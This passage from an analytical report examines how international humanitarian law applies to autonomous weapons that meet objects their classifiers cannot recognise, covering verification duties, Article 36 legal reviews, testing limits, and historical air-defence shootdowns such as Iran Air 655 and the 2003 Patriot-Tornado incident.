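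The department reversed this position in July 2023. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. According to a footnote, the presumption does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* notes that the revision also added a subsection on feasible precautions for verifying targets. The first precaution listed is to review the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information, which for a classifier would presumably include its test results in similar terrain.

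In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, criticized the new American presumption. They see the treaty's rule for persons as fairly modest. The negotiators replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to avoid confusion with a formal presumption about prisoners of war. The rule applies only when attackers have some reason for doubt, while the American presumption applies from the start and to every kind of object.

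Because of that breadth, if an American gun detects an object that fits no class, its crew should begin by presuming that the object is protected. However, the manual does not state how much information overcomes the presumption, so it is unclear whether a score of 45 for "attack drone" would *indicate* a military objective. A legal practitioner writing in the same series, Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, objected that doubt almost always exists in targeting, so lawyers must be able to tell commanders how much certainty they need. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, also found that the revision left confusion about how to implement it.

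### Objects that the treaty's presumption leaves out

The treaty's presumption for objects is narrower than the American one. Nasu and Watts read it as excluding means of transport, installations and communication facilities, since these are not devoted solely to civilian purposes. The presumption also covers only doubt about an object's *use*, so it does not apply when attackers are unsure whether the location of a hill or bridge makes it a military objective.

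Article 52(3) is written for attackers who know what an object is but not how the enemy is using it, as with a school that may house a command post. A classifier that has no label for an object usually cannot identify what the object is. If it cannot distinguish a tractor from a rocket launcher, it also cannot determine whether the presumption applies.

The rule for persons protects anyone whose status is in doubt, so it has no such gap. But a weapon can apply this rule only if it detects a person, and the gun's software has no class for the pilot of the ultralight.

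The duty to verify gives a better reason to hold fire. It applies to every target, including vehicles and aircraft, and attackers may strike only military objectives. The ICRC holds that whenever an object's status is in doubt, attackers must assess whether they have sufficient indications to justify an attack. A munition that has found only an object it cannot identify normally lacks such indications. So a search missile over farmland should not attack the unknown object, even if lawyers disagree about whether Article 52(3) covers it.

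### Classifier confidence is not legal doubt

Contrary to the second premise, failing to recognize an object does not always mean that its legal status is in doubt. A classifier's score reflects how closely sensor data resemble examples of a class. A vehicle of an unknown model that is firing rockets at troops may match no class, yet nobody watching would doubt that it is a military objective.

The opposite mismatch, in which two scenes look alike to a sensor but differ in law, is more dangerous. The ICRC describes one soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and another preparing to shoulder one and attack, whose movements could look similar to a sensor. Teaching the software to recognize white flags would not resolve the ambiguity, since some states treat the flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. Protection can also depend on motive. A camera could record the same scene whether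 a civilian steals weapons from a base for personal gain or to help the enemy, but only the civilian helping the enemy loses protection, and only during the theft.

The rule of doubt can therefore apply when the classifier has no doubt at all.

The ICRC concludes from such examples that nobody can reduce these assessments to numerical values in a target profile. Sari disagrees, reading the treaty as prescribing what must happen when information is insufficient, but not who or what must apply that standard. A system that withholds fire below a set confidence level therefore implements the presumption, provided a reasonable commander would accept that level.

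Sari's argument is strongest where a sensor measures the feature that makes a target lawful. The Harpy compares radar signals with a library of signals from hostile air-defence systems, and transmitting those signals is the radars' function in combat. Sari contrasts it with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that can match camera images against learned characteristics of a target type. Those characteristics are only proxies for the ones that make a target lawful. Shaya's radar experiments showed how badly proxies can fail. A network identified vehicles largely from the ground around them, so a threshold on its score would not test for doubt about the vehicle.

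Hughes accepts that deep-learning target recognition could be lawful in some very narrow circumstances, but opposes its use in fully autonomous weapons unless engineers can make the algorithms explainable and able to understand context. That condition is probably too strict for a gun defending a ship in empty waters, but a confidence threshold alone seems unlikely to be enough for weapons that search for people or trucks to attack.

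### Incoming missiles and self-defence

These rules also apply to defensive fire. Article 49(1) defines an attack as violence against an enemy "whether in offence or in defence", so firing a ship's gun at an approaching enemy missile is an attack. The missile is a military objective by nature, so no doubt remains once the crew has identified it. The case is harder when a fast object could be either a missile or a civilian aircraft in trouble.

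Forces under attack have less time, so fewer checks are feasible. William Boothby, a specialist in targeting law whom Nasu and Watts quote, goes further and argues that forces facing a surprise attack may be justified in firing at an object simply because it looks dubious. On that view, an unfamiliar appearance could be a reason to fire, which reverses the usual default.

Boothby adds that context is critical, which limits how the point applies to the gun at the base. The ultralight is dubious, but the crew can watch it for two minutes. Treating it like a missile that appears four seconds from impact would skip checks that are still feasible.

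In an armed conflict, the targeting rules govern what a state's forces may hit even when the state is acting in self-defence, because the right of self-defence concerns whether it may use force at all. Outside an armed conflict, the Protocol's targeting rules do not apply, and human rights law generally restricts lethal force more tightly.

### When verification has to happen

A person or a machine must verify a target before a weapon hits it. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can finish verifying targets before activating a weapon that will select its own. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that states still had to decide, among other questions, how far ahead people may make legal assessments. Lawyers disagree partly because some read the law as regulating only effects, which would allow any mix of people and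 machines if the results are lawful, while others think it also requires human judgment.

Sari argues that nobody can finish verifying a target when activating an autonomous weapon. The duty to verify has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. Before launching a Harpy, a commander can decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets but cannot confirm that a particular radar is one of them, because nobody has found it yet.

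The treaty's wording supports this reading, since it requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", not a category. In the war crimes appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the judges likewise refused to assess attacks by the character of the zones where they took place and required a case-by-case distinction between civilians and combatants. NATO's targeting procedure also ends with positive identification of the specific target just before the strike.

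Sari then argues that software may perform parts of the duty to verify targets, while commanders remain responsible for it. If machines were never allowed to make legal assessments, only people could verify targets, and every autonomous weapon would be unlawful because no person can verify an unknown object before activating the weapon. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. If people could feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, the commander must normally involve them.

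The same problem affects proportionality, because a commander cannot weigh civilian harm against the value of destroying a target that nobody has found. Sari sees three solutions. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which slows it down. It can assess proportionality itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI. Or programmers can make it disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians. That default would severely limit the weapon's usefulness and protect only the civilians it detects.

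The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when the user activates the weapon, because people cannot intervene in target selection after that. The user must therefore assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of operation, including reasonably foreseeable changes. This is realistic only if target types, area, time and number of strikes are tightly limited and no civilians are present. If a user activates a weapon without knowing what besides enemy vehicles could trigger it, the ICRC considers that an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits.

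This approach has a good logical basis, because if every object that could trigger a strike is a lawful target, then whichever one does so is lawful too. Sari would reply that approving rocket launchers as a category does not establish that the object on the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. The strength of this objection depends on where the weapon is used. An advance assessment could be almost as good as checking each target for a CAPTOR mine in deep water, where only submarines come near, but not for a weapon used on farmland.

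The ICRC also wants commanders to continue their assessment after activation, by collecting information during the attack where feasible, and to be able to cancel the attack. So in practice, a careful commander would do many of the same things under either view.

### An unfamiliar vehicle in an area cleared for attack

Suppose a commander approves attacks on enemy self-propelled guns, a kind of tracked artillery, in a valley between 2 and 4 p.m. A survey at 1:30 finds no civilians there. A loitering munition will attack anything that scores at least 90 as a self-propelled gun. At 3:10 a civilian drives into the valley in a tracked forestry machine with a long boom, a type of vehicle the munition has no class for.

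On the ICRC's view, the commander must consider at 2 p.m. what else could trigger a strike before 4 p.m. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres per hour can travel 60 kilometres in two hours, so an empty valley at 1:30 does little to rule out vehicles arriving later. If the commander could reasonably expect similar civilian machines to enter and trigger strikes, activating the munition is an indiscriminate attack, even if the forestry machine never arrives. With a ten-minute window, only vehicles within 5 kilometres could reach the valley at that speed, and observers might be able to watch them all. The commander could also close the road or use a weapon that an operator aims.

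In Sari's view, the decision at 2 p.m. establishes only that enemy self-propelled guns are lawful targets. Verification of this particular vehicle happens after 3:10. If the vehicle scores 60, the munition does not attack, which satisfies the presumption if 90 is a reasonable threshold. If it scores 95, the munition attacks, and whether the commander has complied with the law depends on how well the classifier distinguishes artillery from tracked machinery and whether a person could have checked. If the link was working and an operator needed only ten seconds to look, the duty to do everything feasible probably required the operator to look.

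At 60 points, the driver survives under either view. At 95, the ICRC's approach protects the driver better, because it can keep the munition out of the valley without relying on the munition to detect its own mistake. But the enemy's guns may then go on firing at the commander's troops. If the munition launches and an operator recognizes the forestry machine during the dive, the duty to cancel applies under both views, though canceling helps only if the munition can still abort.

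Neither approach guarantees the driver's safety. The treaty's negotiators rejected a proposal to make attackers *ensure* that they had identified targets correctly, and instead required them to do what was feasible. A commander could close the road, keep the window short and use a well-tested munition, and the driver could still die without anyone breaking the law. The commander also cannot practically test the classifier in the field, and has to rely on what testers and legal reviewers learned before the weapon entered service.

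## How Article 36 reviews deal with situations nobody foresaw

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The lawyers who review a weapon usually see it long before a commander does, while engineers can still change it. They can also ask for tests that nobody could run in the field. However, they judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, which seems to exclude encounters with objects that nobody foresaw.

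### Who has to hold reviews, and who does

When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, some wanted an international body to assess new weapons. The idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), and Article 36 left the task to each government.

Article 36 binds only the Protocol's parties, but lawyers have found wider grounds for the duty to review weapons. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) says the duty arguably applies to every state, since no state may use illegal weapons and a responsible state would check that its weapons are legal. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, rely on the duty to "ensure respect" for the law in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which bind nearly every country. Their argument matters for software because this duty,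 unlike the one in Article 36, continues after a weapon enters service.

The United States and Israel review weapons under national policy, without conceding that a treaty or custom requires them to. American reviews began in 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. Military lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. The gun at the base needs this review even though Directive 3000.09 exempts it from senior approval.

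Nobody knows exactly how many states hold reviews, because Article 36 does not require states to report them. In 2006, eight states were known to have a review procedure: Australia, Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Estonia and Finland have since formalized theirs. Rain Liivoja, who has taken part in the UN talks, still put the number at "a handful" in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, and said that even fewer publish any reviews. Even if the true number were 20, that would be about one in nine parties to Additional Protocol I.

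### A review of the gun, step by step

No treaty sets out how to conduct a review, so the ICRC's guide is the usual starting point. Suppose a government that has joined the Protocol wants to buy the gun that guards the base.

The reviewers first decide what to review. Under the guide, a weapon counts as new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, even if another army has used it for years. The review also covers the tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures that go with the weapon, including the crew's instructions on when to switch on automatic fire.

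Next, the reviewers look for a specific ban on the weapon. Treaties prohibit poison, blinding lasers and, for states that have joined the relevant convention, anti-personnel mines, but they don't prohibit automatic guns. The reviewers then apply the general rules, checking whether the crew can direct the gun at a specific military objective and limit its effects. Under the guide, if no existing rule covers a weapon, reviewers should consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

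An accurate gun will pass most of this easily. Older reviews could often stop here, because the soldier who fired a rifle was responsible for choosing a lawful target. When software chooses the target, reviewers also have to consider whether the weapon, used as planned, lets its users obey the law of targeting. William Boothby has argued for this extension, and the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons moved toward the same position in 2023. In its consensus report, quoted by Liivoja, the group called on reviewers to consider a weapon's technical performance, intended use, possible tasks and types of targets.

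The reviewers need evidence, including a full technical description of the gun and data on the accuracy and reliability of its targeting mechanism. They can then approve the gun, reject it, or approve it with conditions.

### Expected encounters with unexpected objects

The ICRC's guide quotes an official commentary under which states need only assess a weapon's "normal or expected use", not every possible misuse. Without that limit, few if any weapons could pass review, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

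When an ultralight appears, the crew is still using the gun exactly as the manual instructs. This counts against an argument that a programme office could make, that the ultralight falls outside the review because nobody expected it, the gun has no class for it, and a reviewer cannot assess the effects of an encounter that nobody has described.

Reviewers should expect the gun to meet an object outside its classes, even though they cannot say what the object will be. Suppose the chance of meeting at least one such object is 2 percent on any given day, and the days are independent. Over a 180-day deployment, the chance of at least one such meeting is 1 − 0.98¹⁸⁰, or about 97 percent.

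Reviewers already think this way about ammunition when they consider how many shells will fail to explode without predicting which ones. The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer can fire a thousand shells and count the duds, but nobody can draw a fair sample of objects that nobody has thought of. How often the gun will encounter something it does not recognize therefore remains uncertain. A reviewer can still find out whether the designers chose a response for those cases or left it to chance.

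It seems better to read "expected use" as including such encounters. Otherwise, a manufacturer could narrow the review by foreseeing less. If the engineers had listed ultralights as a hazard, reviewers would have had to consider them, so it would be strange if leaving them off the list removed the duty.

The 2023 UN text sets a fairly low standard. Reviews must seek to assess whether a weapon is "capable of being used" lawfully. A gun that shoots at every slow aircraft could meet that standard on a remote island with closed airspace. The review would then protect pilots only if it also restricted the gun to that setting.

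### Whether guidance covers the default response

Neither the ICRC's guide nor the UN group's 2023 conclusion tells reviewers to examine what a weapon does when it does not recognize an input. The question could come up under reliability or technical performance, but a reviewer could follow either document without considering it. Michael Meier, an American government lawyer, came closer in 2016 when he argued that a weapon that learns needs safeguards that make it stop and seek operator input if it fails to perform as intended. Like the Pentagon's termination clause, his safeguards do not cover a gun that misidentifies an aircraft without registering any failure.

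A method from Damian Copeland, an Australian colonel and military lawyer, could fill the gap. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Copeland proposed reviewing autonomous weapons function by function. Reviewers list what the system does, find out which functions international law regulates, and assess whether each of those can comply. Applied to the gun, the method might produce questions like these:

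| Function | Legal duty | Question about unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the gun mount | None specific | None |
| Classifying an object | Verify the target as far as feasible | How often does the gun give a known label to types that testers withheld? |
| Selecting a target | Attack only military objectives | Which limits still hold if the label is wrong? |
| Responding when no label fits | Treat people in doubt as civilians, and verify | What does the gun do, and what if no operator answers? |
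| Ceasing fire | Cancel an attack on an unlawful target | How fast can the crew stop a burst? |

The fourth row appears only if someone recognizes the default as a function. In a munition that attacks nothing outside its library, holding fire may not have its own software, so an engineer listing functions could easily skip it. Errors in one function can also carry over into the next, so a gun might pass every row and still fail as a whole.

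The Australian Defence Force convened two meetings in Sydney on such problems. For the March 2023 meeting, researchers read a decade of written submissions to the UN talks and found that states' discussion of reviews had developed little. They drew 18 discussion points from the submissions, which the participants expanded into 30 "elements of possible good practice". The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) lists six challenges from that meeting. Two are directly relevant to unfamiliar inputs, although none covers how a system should respond to them by default. Reviewers need more information about context than they usually get, and the environment may change during deployment, which makes it harder to separate reviewing a weapon from advising a commander who is using it.

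*Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the April 2024 meeting, where experts from eight states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, discussed definitions, security, industry's role, and the mix of disciplines a review needs. Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine were not among the eight, so the meeting lacked several of the countries with the most reason to know how these weapons behave in combat. A third meeting followed in Geneva in March 2025 (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

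### Limits on use as conditions of approval

A reviewer who cannot predict how a gun will respond to an ultralight aircraft can still restrict where and when the gun operates. If a weapon is lawful only in some settings, the ICRC's guide recommends attaching conditions to its approval and writing them into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise propose restrictions where a weapon cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably. Goussac and Liivoja go further, arguing that a robust review of military AI must identify the conditions for lawful use, not just give a single verdict on the design.

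For the gun, reviewers might allow automatic fire only while the airspace is closed to civilian traffic and the transponder receiver is working, and require an operator to renew permission after three engagements. They could also set the default response, for example by requiring the gun to hold fire and alert the crew when an object scores below 90, unless the object is within ten seconds of the fence.

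Conditions of the first kind work even when the gun misidentifies an object with high confidence, but they usually reach the crew as written instructions. A tired sergeant may not know that the receiver has failed, or may leave automatic fire on after the airspace reopens. Reviewers can ask engineers to build a condition into the gun, so that automatic fire switches off when the receiver stops working. They cannot do this for every condition, because the gun cannot detect, for example, that somebody forgot to send a flight-safety notice.

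### Updates, and systems that learn after fielding

Under the ICRC's guide, a weapon that has passed a review needs another if somebody modifies it. That was manageable when a modification meant a new warhead, but Goussac and Liivoja point out that contractors increasingly deliver military AI as a service and keep updating or retraining it, so somebody has to decide when a change makes the weapon "new" enough to review again.

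A full legal review of every update would defeat the purpose of updating. If a review takes two months, a base stays exposed to a new drone model for that long, however quickly engineers revise the classifier. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* argues that the pace of front-line innovation in Ukraine already strains American policy on weapons reviews, and that Washington should consider changing it before autonomous weapons spread further.

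Reviewers could examine the gun's limits and default response thoroughly once, then approve additions to its drone library after a short check. Any change to the limits, the firing threshold or the default would require another full review. The short check would have to cover old objects as well as new ones, because adding a drone to the library could change how the gun labels ultralights, much as extra images of some vehicles made Shaya's network worse at recognizing others.

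Weapons that keep learning in the field are harder to review, because no engineer decides when they change. Reviewers would ideally approve in advance everything the weapon might learn, but it has too many possible experiences to examine. They can instead repeat the review at intervals, each time covering the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could learn before the next review. Suppose a gun may lower its own firing threshold by at most one point a week, and lawyers review it every four weeks. If the threshold is now 90, the lawyers must be satisfied with every setting down to 86. Without a limit on what the gun can learn between reviews, they would not know what behaviour they were approving.

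What the system learns matters as much as how fast it learns. A gun that learns to aim further ahead of a fast drone is only improving at a task reviewers have already approved. But if it learns that firing at 80 points destroys more drones than firing at 90, it has loosened a restriction the approval depended on. Boothby considers learning acceptable if it helps a weapon detect civilians more reliably, and unlawful if it relaxes limits that reflect targeting law.

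Letting two hundred guns learn at different sites also creates a practical difficulty, because they will become two hundred slightly different weapons. It would be far easier to collect their data, train one new version, test it and send it to all of them, but the guns would adapt more slowly.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Borgesano look for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, whose code also changes over time, raising the same question of when to repeat a review. The comparison helps with timing, but a programmer who edits code normally knows what changed, whereas retraining can alter a network's behaviour on inputs nobody checked.

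### Secrecy and the missing pass mark

Governments keep the results of weapon reviews secret, as they do a weapon's settings, so outsiders usually cannot find out whether a particular weapon passed or on what conditions. Goussac and Liivoja accept this, but want states to share how they conduct reviews, at what stages and against which standards. A state could do so by publishing a checklist that includes the question "what does the weapon do when it recognizes nothing?" without revealing the answer for any weapon.

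Even if states shared a review method, they could still disagree about how well a weapon must perform. Some lawyers would require a machine to meet the standard of a trained human operator, and would prefer it to do better where possible. Others would require more reliability when the consequences of failure are worse. No treaty specifies which standard applies, and states' differences over how much doubt the law tolerates also affect their reviews.

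A gun can meet the human standard on average and still do worse than a human crew on aircraft it does not recognize. Suppose testers send 1,000 civilian aircraft past the base, ten of them ultralights. A human crew wrongly fires at five aircraft, none of them an ultralight. The gun wrongly fires at only three, but all three are ultralights. It makes fewer errors overall while attacking 30 percent of the one type it does not know. A reviewer who wants to protect pilots of unfamiliar aircraft has to set a separate pass mark for those aircraft, and ten ultralights are too few to measure the gun's error rate precisely.

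Goussac and Liivoja argue that reviews have a more fundamental limit, because each state applies the law as it reads it. One state's review cannot settle for all states how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of AI should be forbidden. Two governments could review the same gun carefully and honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

### Why test cases cannot cover novelty

Reviewers rarely test weapons themselves and rely on test results from others, often the manufacturer, which may hold most of the data and have commercial reasons not to share it. Goussac and Liivoja add that AI makes such results harder to use, because its reasoning can be opaque and ordinary tests may not reveal how it fails in unfamiliar conditions or after an opponent has tampered with its training data.

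Even a cooperative manufacturer does not have time to test every combination of conditions. Suppose testers list 40 kinds of object, 10 viewing angles, 6 kinds of weather, 5 backgrounds and 4 levels of jamming. Trying every combination once would take 48,000 trials, or 100 days of testing around the clock at three minutes per trial, and would still not cover objects missing from the list.

Statistics help testers estimate error rates for familiar objects. If the gun fires at none of 300 civilian aircraft in independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 1 percent. (The limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.) But this holds only if the aircraft it later encounters resemble those in the trials. If all 300 were airliners and light aeroplanes, the result is almost no help in predicting whether the gun would fire at ultralights.

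Testers can imitate novelty by withholding whole types of object from the developers. Better still, an independent team can choose the test objects and not tell the developers what they are. Before an autonomous gun reaches a base, for example, the team could test it on objects it has never encountered, such as a hot-air balloon, a kite and an ultralight. Each object is new to the system only once, because engineers will add it to the training data afterwards.

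The default response is much easier to test than the detector that is supposed to trigger it. Testers can feed an "unfamiliar" flag directly into the software and check whether the gun stops, whether the crew gets an alert, and whether the gun stays stopped if nobody answers. This test doesn't require an unfamiliar object, so reviewers could reasonably demand it for every weapon. It doesn't show whether the detector would raise the flag in the field.

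Simulation allows many more trials than live testing, and no pilot has to fly past a live gun. Software can send thousands of virtual ultralights with different wings, engines and flight paths, and combine them with fog, jamming and a simultaneous drone attack. It can also generate odd shapes that no engineer drew. But every shape comes from rules that somebody programmed, and the simulated sensor may not behave like the real one. Rainey and colleagues' detector, built from simulated radar images, often flagged real images of the same vehicles as unfamiliar. A million simulated trials can therefore measure the gun's performance in the simulation very precisely and still give the wrong estimate of its performance at the base.

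The Pentagon is counting on newer test methods to get weapons to troops faster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the Pentagon needed to update its policies to support that effort.

### American testing and oversight capacity

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The director's office does not conduct legal reviews, but it is one of the few sources of evidence independent of the people who want to field a weapon. On May 27, 2025 the defense secretary ordered it to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute and to cut its workforce. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian positions before and after:

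| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office recovered some positions, mostly in space and cyber. Land and expeditionary warfare, which presumably covers a gun guarding a base, fell from 19 positions to 5. Over the same period the office cut its list of programmes under oversight from 265 to 173, for several reasons. Even so, it had about 3.8 programmes per authorized civilian position in January 2026, compared with about 3.0 before the staff cuts.

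The reorganization streamlined some processes, but staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Some staff worried that the military services could use a faster acquisition route, the "middle tier", to avoid certain operational tests. Legal reviewers of an autonomous weapon acquired this way might have little evidence beyond the manufacturer's own.

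Oversight of AI specifically is also thin. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 14, 2026 audit, examined how the Pentagon applies its own guidance on responsible AI. The auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and the projects included automatic target recognition. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use, and that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidance. The division responsible for the guidance had filled three of its ten positions by February.

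These answers are a weak basis for conclusions about weapons. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from June to August 2025, some projects were at an early stage, and the auditors warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026.

Lawyers can review a fielded weapon again only if they learn that its software or surroundings have changed, which monitoring can reveal. Seven of the ten officials said that someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. If more ultralights start flying near the base and nobody monitors how the gun labels them, the reviewers may not learn of the change until the gun shoots one down.

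## What happened when air defences fired or held fire in error

Air-defence crews have faced decisions like those at the base for decades, often with software that tracked and classified objects. Some crews killed airline passengers or pilots on their own side, and others did nothing while an attacker approached. Official investigations of these errors are the best public evidence of how default responses work in combat, although people made most of the fatal decisions.

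| Incident | What was there | What the crew or system took it for | Default that applied | Time to decide | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Iraqi jet with anti-ship missiles | A jet with no hostile intent | Hold fire | About 2 minutes after the first launch | 37 |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Climbing airliner | Descending fighter | Fire in defence | Under 4 minutes | 290 |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Ballistic missile | False alarm | Drop the track | None, as no target appeared | 28 |
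| Tornado, 2003 | British jet | Anti-radiation missile | Fire in defence | About 1 minute | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | US Navy jet | Ballistic missile | Fire once launchers are ready | Unclear | 1 |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Climbing airliner | Cruise missile | Hold fire without approval, which the operator ignored | Seconds | 176 |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Attack drone | Nothing, or a bird | No action | About 4 minutes | 3 |
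| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Two US Navy jets | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Fire in defence | Unclear | 0 |

### Two airliners

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, which Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the ship's recordings showed a steady climb inside a civil airway and a civilian transponder code. But men in the control room reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. One had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and the captain fired two missiles.

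Fogarty thought that stress had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The case is some evidence for automation, because the computer had the correct altitude when the crew did not. But Aegis left the identification to the crew. A machine with a rule to shoot at anything that approaches and does not answer would also have fired at the Airbus, even with accurate altitude data.

In the early hours of January 8, 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences expected retaliation. That morning a crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after takeoff. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, so the directions on its display were wrong by more than 100 degrees and the airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be coming from somewhere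 else. The operator took it for a cruise missile, tried to report it to a command centre, got no reply and fired. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. A Canadian forensic team later found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but considered Iran's account incomplete.

The crew's procedures prohibited firing when the operator could not reach the command centre. Directive 3000.09's termination clause sets nearly the same default. The rule was sound in this case, and a software lock could have enforced it. But the lock would also have stopped the crew from firing at a real cruise missile whenever an enemy jammed the link.

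### How Patriot's automatic mode reached the battlefield

The US Army's Patriot missile system came closer than either of these to an autonomous weapon. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only after an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode therefore makes the Patriot an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

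Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard had few friendly objects to confuse with its targets, and a country under nuclear attack would accept a lot of risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode's rules too "brittle" for use against ordinary air threats, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use the automatic mode.

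That changed with the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched Patriot to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley writes that the Army came home very pleased with the results and relied on automatic mode more than it should have. His 1992 paper warning of the dangers had little effect. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense.

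### The Tornado

Late on March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They interrogated the object electronically and got no reply. They fired, and both airmen died instantly.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight groups of contributory factors, starting with the criteria Patriot used to recognize hostile missiles. The criteria covered flight profile and a few other characteristics, and programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. A descending Tornado met these criteria. The RAF's board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on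 the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The board's criticism seems right for that war, but broad criteria are one way to prepare for a missile that nobody has catalogued, since a new model will probably still fly somewhat like the old ones. Criteria limited to Iraq's known missiles would have spared the Tornado but might have let through an unfamiliar missile that Iraq had bought in secret.

Identification failed at both the battery and the aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) works by sending a coded signal to an aircraft, whose transponder sends back a coded reply. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and the Tornado also had an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could read Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. Ground crew had checked the system before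 the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the flight.

Patriot's software treated the lack of a transponder reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. Missiles never reply, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't either. During the 30 days that the Defense Science Board studied, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the transponder had been silent on one sortie in 1,000 (a rate invented for illustration), 41 friendly flights and nine missiles would have failed to reply, so more than four in five of the silent objects would have been friendly.

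The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The crew also lacked a wider view of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they depended on a radio relay through a nearby battery.

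*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported US Central Command's finding that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown, though other systems might have prevented it if they had not failed. This blames the software a little too much, because the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile and concluded that a single Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

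### The F/A-18

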